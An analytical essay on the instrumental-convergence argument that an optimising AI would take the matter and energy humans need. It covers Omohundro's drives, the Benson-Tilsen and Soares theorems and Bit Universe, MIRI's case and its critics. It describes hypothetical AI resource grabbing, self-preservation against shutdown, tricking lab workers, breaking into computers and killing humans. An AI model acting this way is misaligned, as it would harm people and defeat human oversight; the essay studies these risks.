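# Would an optimising AI convert the resources humans depend on, and is "a better use for matter" a human-centred idea?

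## The claim that an AI would put our matter to other uses

A well-known argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the fact that people depend on matter and energy, including food, water, metals, sunlight and the substance of their own bodies. A machine able to rearrange matter on a large scale could use all of this for some other purpose, and people would not survive if nothing in that purpose protected them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on AI risk, gave the argument its most quoted form in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but "you are made out of ...". *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes the version in circulation today, which differs by a few words but has the same meaning.

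Yudkowsky was describing an AI that could rearrange the whole solar system to fit its target, using molecular nanotechnology, meaning tools that build things atom by atom. In the chapter, he offers a guess at how an AI might get this technology. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and get somebody to mix the vials that come back, through payment or trickery. Just before the famous sentence, he writes that the rearrangement kills us if the AI does not choose it according to how it affects existing things such as living bodies.

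The claim is only that an AI *can* use human atoms for something else, which is true of almost anyone. It does not assume that the AI hates people or that human atoms are especially useful. Readers take the sentence to mean that the AI *would* use them, but that conclusion needs further premises about the AI's goal, what using the atoms would require, and what alternatives the AI has.

Human bodies would also supply very little matter, since eight billion people weigh less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth. A more serious version of the argument concerns what people need to stay alive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that human survival depends on scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses. Superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more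 capable than any human, could for example harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If they found uses for it that served their goals better than keeping people alive, human survival would become unlikely. On this version, losing sunlight would be enough to kill people, even if no AI used the atoms in their bodies.

### The terms, with a paperclip machine

Suppose a company builds an AI to make paperclips, and the AI can plan, do research and run industries. It is an *optimiser*, a system that selects actions by how far it expects them to bring about states it ranks highly. An optimiser need not have feelings or be conscious. In his chapter, Yudkowsky also counts natural selection as an optimisation process, because it builds intricate machinery without a mind.

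A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an optimiser prefers. For the paperclip machine the simplest one is a count, so that a world with 1,000,001 paperclips scores one point more than a world with 1,000,000. Plans have uncertain results, so the machine weights each outcome $o$ of a plan $\pi$ by its probability and adds up:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\,U(o)$$

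It then picks the plan with the highest total. A plan with an even chance of making ten million paperclips or none scores five million, so it beats a plan that is certain to make four million.

Making paperclips is the machine's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Steel, electricity and factory space are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help it make paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with airline passengers. Everybody on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a separate urge to buy tickets.

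*Indifference* to something means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to it. Our machine is indifferent to people because its utility function has no term for them. If an inhabited world and an empty one each contain a million paperclips, they get the same score. If the empty world has one more paperclip, the machine ranks it higher. Proponents of the argument think indifference is dangerous because a consideration with zero weight is outweighed by any other, however slight.

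*Resource conversion* means changing matter or energy into a form that serves the goal of the system converting it. Drawing a steel bar into wire and melting down a hospital for the steel in its frame are both conversion. For a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, the two differ only in how much time and energy they take.

### From Minsky's theorem prover to Bostrom's two theses

Before the paperclip machine, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Such a machine might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers to work on it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, in which Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the general argument into a mathematical model, cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook for the story. The example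 is interesting because the goal is immaterial, yet searching for a proof still takes hardware and electricity.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The AI can use matter both to build the factories and to make the paperclips. The example presumably uses a silly, harmless-looking goal so that nobody can blame the outcome on a malicious instruction.

 

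In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised from single examples to nearly all capable systems. He defines drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. The paper's key premise, as quoted by Arbital, is that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", meaning space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). In his *AGI-08 Talk*, which he posted in 2009, Omohundro says explicitly that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

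Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the idea but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may resist. He points out that people reliably file tax returns without any drive to do so. One of the paper's two theses, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

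*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom writes that attaining these instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals" and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects to that inference. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become one, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, and a forecast of what an AI will do depends on what is rational for it to pursue.

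According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to judge paperclips pointless and stop making them. The convergence thesis lets us guess that the machine will seek matter and energy, even if we don't know its goal. Neither thesis covers every case. Arbital describes convergence as a claim about defaults, and gives the example of a person who treasures one particular oak and won't cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve most other possible goals.

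Bostrom's example of the danger is conditional too. An AI that calculates the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, but not once it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity. In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that humans might be threats to such a system and "certainly constitute physical resources". These are different reasons for harm, and the atoms sentence concerns only the second. An AI with no use for people's land might still kill them to stop them from switching it off. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give both reasons in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, arguing that a machine with almost any final goal would want the resources we depend on and would also recognise that we object, which makes us an obstacle.

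### Using matter well and getting more of it

The phrase "a better use for matter" conflates efficiency with resource acquisition, which Omohundro (2007) lists as separate drives in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. In his account, efficiency leads to faster algorithms, compressed data and structures precise to the atom, while resource acquisition leads to competition and rapid physical expansion.

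Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the drives for efficiency and acquisition with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. To be more efficient, the robot improves its search algorithm, since it does the work once and benefits for the rest of its existence. It also shifts resources among its own parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them. These changes don't affect anyone else. The acquisition drive leads it to seek more computing power, and more money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro gives breaking into computers and robbing banks as examples of how it might get them.

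*Instrumental efficiency* means getting more of whatever one's goal counts as output from a given stock of matter, energy and time. Suppose the paperclip machine starts with one tonne of steel and a fixed design of one gram per clip. If it wastes a fifth of the steel, it makes 800,000 clips. With perfect efficiency it makes 1,000,000, and it can make more only if it gets more steel. A tendency to efficiency, however strong, does not by itself give the machine a reason to take that steel from the hospital.

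The prediction that an AI would convert the resources humans depend on therefore also requires the AI to acquire more resources. Greater efficiency can strengthen or weaken its reason to do so, depending on its goal. A paperclip machine's output is $P = eR$, where $R$ is its stock of steel in tonnes and $e$ is the number of clips it makes per tonne. If its goal is to make as many clips as possible, the improvement from 800,000 to 1,000,000 clips per tonne gives it more reason to acquire steel, because each extra tonne yields more clips. If its goal is to fill an order for 500,000 clips, the same improvement reduces the steel it needs from 625 kilograms to 500. Filling such an order is a *satiable goal*, one that a system can fully or almost fully meet with limited resources.

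A wheat field enters an AI's calculation only if the AI already ranks plans that take the field alongside plans that leave it. If a powerful enough AI treated everything within reach as its stock, the field would be badly used material, but that doesn't explain why the AI would treat the field as its stock.

An AI's drive to acquire resources does not by itself show that it would take the ones people depend on. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others runs from trade to murder, and he also expects systems to look for new ways of using what exists, such as solar and fusion energy. Most resources are in space, far from anyone. Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering and processing matter, or whose equally powerful rivals have already claimed the resources. To conclude that people would lose what they live on,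 one has to show that taking it is part of the machine's best available plan, not merely that the machine would benefit from more matter.

### A prediction and a possible value judgement

The dispute involves two questions, and people often answer one when asked the other. The first is whether an optimising AI would convert the resources humans depend on. The second is whether predicting this presupposes a human value judgement that matter has better and worse uses and that leaving it alone is a waste.

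Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Someone might predict conversion while thinking it a catastrophe, just as a forecaster can predict a flood without approving of it. A prediction free of any value judgement could still be wrong, because the AI's goal was modest or because conversion would take too many resources. A prediction that relied on human ideas of waste might turn out to be right by luck.

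It is reasonable to suspect that "a better use for matter" is a human-centred idea, and Yudkowsky supplies some of the grounds. He spends much of his chapter's opening warning against *anthropomorphism*, attributing human traits to something non-human without sufficient evidence. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky suggests that the artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Critics can likewise ask whether a lump of iron is a resource in itself, or only for creatures with certain projects and a certain way of seeing iron.

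Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil that shows how easily people make this mistake. They told people stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and people still pictured it in strongly human terms. The experiment is evidence about readers' habits, but it doesn't show whether this particular argument makes the same mistake.

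Defenders of the argument hold that an indifferent optimiser takes whatever would help its goal more than the taking would hinder it. Some critics reply that this describes human appetites, or human firms and markets, and that a machine need not resemble them. Others doubt that a non-human mind would identify the same things as resources that humans do, since that depends on its *world model*, its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. Philosophers still disagree about whether calling a use "better" is a judgement about the matter itself or only a statement of how an arrangement of matter relates to a goal.

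Mathematicians and decision theorists have tried to prove how much can be inferred about an AI's behaviour when almost nothing is known about its goal, and they disagree about what the proofs establish. Those who expect AIs to have goals that can be fully satisfied think a capable AI could leave most matter where it is. Others think the danger comes from competition, which could reward expansion whatever any single system prefers. There is also an economic dispute about whether the Earth is such a small share of what an AI could reach that the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Some researchers would rather study what present AI systems do when extra resources come within reach.

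## The argument that an indifferent optimiser takes whatever pays for itself

An optimiser will take human resources, even if it doesn't prefer them to other resources, as long as it gains more than it uses up in taking them and its goal gives it no reason to hold back. Suppose the paperclip machine finds a hospital whose frame contains 500 tonnes of steel, enough for 500 million clips at one gram each. Demolition and haulage use up energy and machine time that could have made 50 million clips. The machine still gains 450 million clips, so it takes the steel. If there is a much richer iron deposit nearby, it mines that as well as taking the steel.

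This is why proponents of the argument aren't persuaded by the reply that better resources exist elsewhere. Unlike a person with one shovel, a machine that can build more shovels doesn't have to choose where to dig. It would demolish the hospital if the steel were more useful to it than the resources the demolition would use up.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, describes the work as a poster for a workshop on AI and ethics. The two researchers say that the theorems are not difficult, and that anyone who already finds the argument obvious will think them trivial. The model is still useful because it makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can reject a specific one. The critics they had in mind included the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued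 that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into $n$ regions. Region $i$ has a state $s_i$, and at each time step the machine picks an action $a_i$ to take there. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the machine's action there, so an action in one region doesn't directly affect the others.

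Regions affect one another only through resources. A "resource" in this model is anything that makes further actions possible, such as steel, sunlight, or knowledge of how to make steel or reach another star. At each step, the machine assigns some of its resources to particular regions and leaves the rest idle. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it assigns there. For example, it can't smelt iron without a furnace. Each action then returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set that went in.

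The machine's utility function adds up a separate score for each region, and it looks only at the final state:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The machine chooses a sequence of actions with the highest total among those its resources allow. Indifference to region $i$ here means that $U_i$ is the same for every state the region could be in. If the machine is indifferent to $H$, the region where people live, then anything it does there is for the sake of other regions.

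Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action in a region a *null action* if it produces no new resources. The name is slightly misleading, because flattening a city is a null action if it yields no new resources, while installing one solar panel in an empty desert is not, once the panel delivers power.

A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in a region that gives back everything it borrows and at some point also yields something new. If it borrows nothing, it is a *free lunch*. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later give it back. The formal definition requires the machine to get its resources back at every time step, so a panel that returns its energy slowly qualifies only if each step is long. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only what that plan leaves idle.

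### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the machine is indifferent to $H$, and some cheap lunch in $H$ is compatible with one of its optimal plans. Then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in $H$.

If the optimal plan already draws something from $H$, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, we can add the cheap lunch to it. The lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them, so the plan for every other region goes ahead as before. Changes to $H$ don't affect the score, because $U_H$ is constant. The enlarged plan therefore scores the same as the original, so it is also optimal.

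This result is weak because it shows only that the machine might take from $H$. A machine with two equally good plans could just as well pick the one that leaves $H$ alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that, to rule out interference, somebody would have to check that no course of action in $H$ is a cheap lunch for any optimal plan.

**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the highest score the machine can reach outside $H$ while using nothing from $H$. Suppose the machine is indifferent to $H$, and a compatible cheap lunch there supplies what it needs for a plan $b$ in the other regions, with

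$$U_{\text{outside}}(b) > u$$

Then *every* optimal plan includes a non-null action in $H$.

In the proof, a plan that takes nothing from $H$ scores at most $u$ outside $H$, plus a constant for $H$. Plan $b$ with the cheap lunch scores more than $u$ outside $H$, plus the same constant. So a plan that takes nothing from $H$ is never the best available.

Apart from indifference, that inequality is the theorem's only requirement of the machine's goal. The extra resources must make some better outcome possible, whether that is more paperclips or a longer search for a proof. If the machine can already do as well as possible without $H$, the inequality fails and Theorem 2 does not apply.

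**Theorem 3** relaxes indifference. Let $\Delta_H$ be the difference in score between the best and the worst state that $H$ could be in, according to the machine's own utility function. If the other conditions hold and

$$U_{\text{outside}}(b) > u + \Delta_H$$

then every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in $H$. In the worst case, the machine gives up the best possible $H$ and gets the worst possible one, which costs it $\Delta_H$. The inequality guarantees that it gains more than this elsewhere. To be safe, then, people need the machine to care about their region by at least as much as the region's resources would add to its other projects. Caring a little may or may not be enough, depending on how much those resources are worth to it.

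None of the theorems shows that the machine takes everything in $H$. A non-null action could be as small as installing the single solar panel in the desert, which would kill nobody. To show that the machine takes everything, one has to repeat the argument for each remaining item, and it holds only while the next item yields at least as much as taking it uses up. The theorems also work out what is optimal for a given goal, but don't measure how many goals satisfy the inequality. Alex Turner's later theorems address that question.

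### The Bit Universe with numbers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The machine can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

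Suppose region $A$ has four bits, all at 0, and region $H$ has four bits, all at 1. The machine starts with no energy. It gives weight 1 to each 1 in $A$ and weight 0 to each 1 in $H$.

If the optimiser spares $H$, it has to get its energy from $A$. It burns one bit to flip a second, then burns a third to flip the fourth, and ends with two 1s and two burnt bits, for a score of 2. If it burns $H$ instead, it gets four units of energy, flips all of $A$ and scores 4. In the notation of Theorem 2, $u = 2$ and $U_{\text{outside}}(b) = 4$, so every optimal plan takes something from $H$, and in this case the only optimal plan takes all of it.

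Now let the machine care about $H$ as well, with a weight $w$ on each 1 there.

| Plan | 1s in $A$ | 1s in $H$ | Score | $w = 0$ | $w = 1/4$ | $w = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare $H$ | 2 | 4 | $2 + 4w$ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Burn two bits of $H$ | 3 | 2 | $3 + 2w$ | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Burn all of $H$ | 4 | 0 | $4$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Sparing $H$ wins only if $2 + 4w > 4$, which means $w > 1/2$. The threshold is 1/2 rather than 1, even though burning a bit in $H$ lets the machine make a new 1 in $A$, because the machine could have made half of those 1s anyway by burning bits in $A$. Two bits of $H$ therefore gain it only one extra 1. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since the most that $H$ can matter is $\Delta_H = 4w$, and $4 > 2 + 4w$ exactly when $w < 1/2$.

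Suppose there is far more fuel elsewhere, with four million bits at 0 in $A$ and $H$ unchanged. Sparing $H$ then yields 2,000,000 in $A$, and burning it yields 2,000,002. The gain is only one part in a million, but an indifferent machine still takes it. The threshold for $w$ stays at 1/2 per bit. This is a reply to Tipler, because in the model the size of the universe doesn't protect $H$ from a machine that always has a use for two more bits. But a concern for $H$ worth only a millionth of the machine's total score would be enough to stop it.

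That last result requires every region outside $H$ to have some weight. Suppose we go back to four bits in $A$ and add a third region of four bits that, like $H$, has no weight. The machine can fill $A$ from the third region and score 4 without touching $H$. Burning $H$ then adds nothing to the score, so only some of the optimal plans spare it. Theorem 1 still applies, but Theorem 2 no longer does.

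So far $H$ has been in the state that scores highest. Suppose its four bits start at 0 instead, with $A$'s four bits at 0 as before. The machine now has eight bits at 0 and no energy, so the most it can do is burn four and flip the other four. If $w$ is below 1, it burns all of $H$ to fill $A$, for a score of 4. If $w$ is above 1, it burns all of $A$ and flips every bit in $H$, for a score of $4w$. Whatever the weight, every bit in $H$ changes. Leaving $H$ as it was would have scored only 2.

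In the first case, a high weight protected $H$ only because $H$ already had the pattern the machine valued. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, whatever weight the machine gives to $H$, at most one bit there is still 0 at the end. They then suppose that people live in $H$ and have their own preferences about its pattern. People who liked an even mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it under every weight, because the machine would either use the region as fuel or turn it into a uniform row of 1s. So a machine that gives the human region a high weight can be as destructive as an indifferent one if it values the wrong features.

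### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The model assumes that utility is additive across regions, but the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't need this assumption when the machine is indifferent. It needs only that the state of $H$ makes no difference to the score, so the other regions could interact in any way.

Scoring only the final state is a more serious restriction. If two histories end in the same state, the machine ranks them equally, so a rule about conduct, such as never taking anything without asking, doesn't fit naturally into the model. People follow such rules all the time, and a developer might try to build a machine that does too. The theorems don't apply to that machine, although they suggest that its rules would have to withstand a strong incentive to break them.

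The conclusion depends largely on the assumption of perfect maximisation. In the first example, the machine can stop at a score of 2 and leave $H$ alone, and it rejects that plan only because another scores higher. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment because it would require near-omniscience. They reply that a system which only approximates a maximiser would very likely strip the same region if it could work out how. This is plausible for a system that keeps searching for better plans. But they also acknowledge that the model doesn't show how capable a limited system must be before it starts to behave this way.

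The theorems also treat resources as harmless to have, because the machine can always leave them idle at no cost, and they let it act in every region at once. Real resources need storage, transport and guarding. Suppose that in the first example the machine must pay some energy up front to reach $H$:

- If access costs one unit, the machine burns one bit of $A$ to pay for it, collects four units from $H$ and flips the three bits left in $A$. It scores 3, which still beats 2.
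- If access costs two units, it scores 2 either way.
- If access costs three units, it scores 1 by taking $H$ and 2 by sparing it.

In the last case the machine would use three units of energy to get four. But it would have burnt three of the four bits it was meant to turn into 1s, and the extra energy would be no use to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise their result by writing that an indifferent system strips a region "whenever doing so yields net resources". That is slightly too strong, because the formal result requires the machine to do the stripping with resources it wasn't otherwise using, and to increase its score rather than just its resources.

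Costs of this kind don't refute the argument, but they turn it into a question of fact about how much it would take to exploit the Earth and how much the Earth would yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the costs would be higher, given the energy in sunlight and biomass and how easily humans already live off a surplus, and Soares applies the same test to the biosphere in *But why would the AI kill us?*

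Finally, the machine has no rivals in the model, and $H$ does not fight back. The authors say that the model can handle other agents only if the machine has general methods for predicting the results of its actions in regions that contain them. It isn't obvious whether this simplification overstates or understates the machine's incentive to take $H$. Resistance makes $H$ harder to take, while a rival that might get there first is a reason to hurry. The simplification probably matters most early on, when a machine is not yet much stronger than the people it would be taking from.

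The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the machine maximises, that it always has a use for more, and that nothing it values depends enough on the present condition of $H$. Within the model, the conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether a real AI would satisfy them.

### Two ways out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares name two ways to avoid the result, each of which drops one of the assumptions. They do not claim that powerful AI must be dangerous.

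The first is not to build powerful autonomous systems that maximise a utility function, or come close to it. Researchers have worked on this under the names "limited optimisation" and "domesticity". The economist Herbert Simon proposed the oldest version in 1956, suggesting that an agent might *satisfice*, meaning that it accepts any plan that passes a set threshold. In the Bit Universe, a machine that accepts any score of 2 or more can use up half of $A$ and stop. But burning $H$ also passes the threshold, so the rule allows that too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a similar worry about real systems, because one sure way to pass a threshold is to build a second, powerful machine that does maximise.

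The other option is to give the machine a goal that includes the right incentives for the human region, so that it changes $H$ only in ways people would welcome. The Bit Universe example with $H$ at 0 shows that this is demanding, because the machine needs the right preferences about the pattern in $H$ and must also give them enough weight. In an earlier paper, Soares recommended combining the two approaches.

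### How MIRI puts the case now

Soares is now president of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute's fullest statement of its position is *The Problem* (2024, last revised December 2025). *The Problem* says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding. It gives three reasons why such an AI would act in ways that kill people, and only one of them is the argument about matter.

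The first reason appears under the heading "Resource extraction". MIRI makes the familiar point that people live on matter and energy that have other uses, but adds the words "on the margin". This means that a little more matter only has to be of some further use to the AI, which is the inequality in Theorem 2. The second reason is competition for control, since people could threaten the AI, if only by building another one with different goals.

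The third is "infrastructure proliferation". An AI that builds self-replicating machinery at great speed would produce waste and heat, and MIRI thinks this could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The 2016 model can't represent this, because it assumes that actions in one region don't disturb the others. This assumption understates the danger, since an AI with no use for $H$ could still ruin it by operating in another region.

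MIRI also responds to the hope that an AI would trade with people rather than rob them. Economists have known since David Ricardo that even a party who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this no longer protects the weaker party once the stronger one gains more by overpowering it. Its example is horses, which people replaced with cars and in many cases turned into glue. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already reached the same conclusion from their model, in which the AI trades for exactly as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. They accept that an AI not much more powerful than humanity as a whole might find trade the easiest way to get what it wants.

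Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* points out that a person's wish for oxygen can be satisfied but their wish to improve the world cannot, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Similarly, an AI with many odd preferences would want everything that was left if it could never fully satisfy just one of them. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could spend more energy checking that the car was red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

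The same page makes the point of the four-million-bit example in words, by comparing people with chimpanzees. Few humans wish chimpanzees harm, and humans already have plenty of land, but they can keep that land and clear the chimpanzees' forest as well. An AI could likewise take both the Earth and the rest of space. Leaving us alone would mean giving up a small share of the available resources, so it "would need to have a reason" to do so.

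The reasoning about a single unsatisfied preference proves less than it seems to, because it can also support the opposite conclusion. If one preference among thousands is enough to make an AI want more matter, another might be enough to make it spare people, as long as that preference outweighs what their resources would add. The argument's proponents accept that this addition is small, so they need a further premise. *Resources for Chapter 5* supplies it by claiming that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". This premise has some support, since almost any open-ended preference gives an AI a use for matter, while only a rather specific one gives it a use for living people. But theorems about optimal plans can't establish how likely today's training methods are to produce that specific preference, which is a question about machine learning.

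*The Problem* argues that developers are very unlikely to produce an AI that cares about people. According to MIRI, developers grow AI systems by adjusting them until their behaviour looks right, and have no method for putting a particular goal inside them or checking that it is there. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. An AI trained to please people might similarly end up wanting something only loosely connected with them. The analogy is suggestive, but such an AI could still have some concern for people, and the analogy doesn't establish how much.

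Neither author has softened his position since. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares sees a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. Soares compared his confidence to that of a chess player who is about to face Magnus Carlsen and knows he will lose, but not which piece will deliver checkmate.

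Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a chess comparison in 2016 to answer critics who say that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's version as a distinction between "hard calls" about the details and "easy calls" about where things end up. This is a good answer to that objection, but we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat us at chess because we know that he is trying to checkmate us and that the rules let only one player win. Critics dispute the corresponding premises about an AI, which are that it would always want more and would not care enough about people to leave them what they need.

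## The objection that the argument projects human drives and institutions onto machines

The premise that an AI would always want more fairly describes some people, many large companies and at least one school of futurist thought. Critics who call the argument anthropomorphic suspect that its proponents unknowingly copied the premise from one of these, but they disagree about which one. A reply to critics who think the premise comes from animal instincts may therefore not answer those who think it comes from capitalism.

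### Appetites that evolution gave to animals

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the biological objection in a chapter for *Possible Minds* (2019), writing that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes history's despots to the evolution of one species of primate. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* also quotes him on the paperclip machine. He argues that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. He maintains his position in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which calls most doom scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

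In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador also cite other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete. They conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun later made a similar point about people. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes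 his remark that most people have no trouble leading groups of people smarter than themselves.

Nearly all of this evidence is about dominance, which is a relation between an animal and its rivals. Taking resources doesn't require a desire for dominance. A herd of elephants with no pecking order still strips the trees it feeds on, and a farmer can plough up a meadow without wanting to dominate the mice that live there. Likewise, the paperclip machine demolished the hospital without any desire for rank.

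Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, gives this reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). Hinton had said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do", and the magazine's writer asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct. He answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it needs to survive. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* who loved Pinker's books were sorry to see him still writing about an "alpha-male lust for domination" instead of instrumental convergence. Their criticism has some merit, although Hinton's first remark shows why people keep interpreting the argument as a claim about instincts.

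An essay about HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, challenges instrumental convergence. Its author, writing for the website Human Progress, accepts that the argument needs no malice or emotion, but objects that the word "goal" is ambiguous. Evolved animals have goals that stay with them wherever they go, because staying alive was a precondition for everything else. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move. No chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". The author thinks developers should always give AI systems confined goals like these, which apply only while the system is running and are subject to further instructions.

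This objection is better than the one about alpha males, but the chess engine is weak evidence for it. The engine searches only over moves on a board, so it can't consider plans to protect its power supply. Omohundro's chess robot, which might break into computers to win more games, has a goal that outlasts each game and can plan in the outside world. Both descriptions may be right, because they describe different machines. The Human Progress author also describes current language models as responding only when queried, which fits a chatbot better than an AI agent working through a long task.

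A time limit also weakens the motive for survival more than the motive for taking resources. Suppose the paperclip machine's goal is to make as many clips as it can by Friday. It has no reason to prevent being unplugged on Saturday, but it could still use the hospital's steel on Wednesday. Only the other half of the author's formula, which makes every goal subject to further instructions, would protect the hospital. MIRI would reply that developers don't know how to train that into a system reliably.

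The essay repeats Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without turning into "ruthless conquistadors", namely women. The example is enough to show that intelligence need not lead to conquest. But the author admits in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals, and Omohundro predicts both tendencies in machines. The author also agrees with Pinker that a monomaniacal AI would be stupid by most standards, while granting that intelligence is orthogonal to goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could be both monomaniacal and highly intelligent.

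The reply that the argument is about means and ends answers the charge that it projects human appetites onto machines, but it doesn't show that the argument predicts much. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, contends that people have defined the concept so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions that were made before there was any evidence and have rarely come true. That record is a reason for caution, but it can't show which step of this argument is wrong.

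Pinker's opponent in 2026 was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Part of their exchange was about a separate issue, how intelligent machines can become. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says his argument requires only that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, until one passes humans. Even if he is right, greater intelligence would not necessarily lead a machine to seek more resources.

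Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". It builds around people at first, then kills nearly all of them because they are in the way. Consensus-1 behaves more like an industrial economy that never stops growing than like an alpha male, a likeness the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had noticed in earlier stories of this kind.

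### The growth-seeking company

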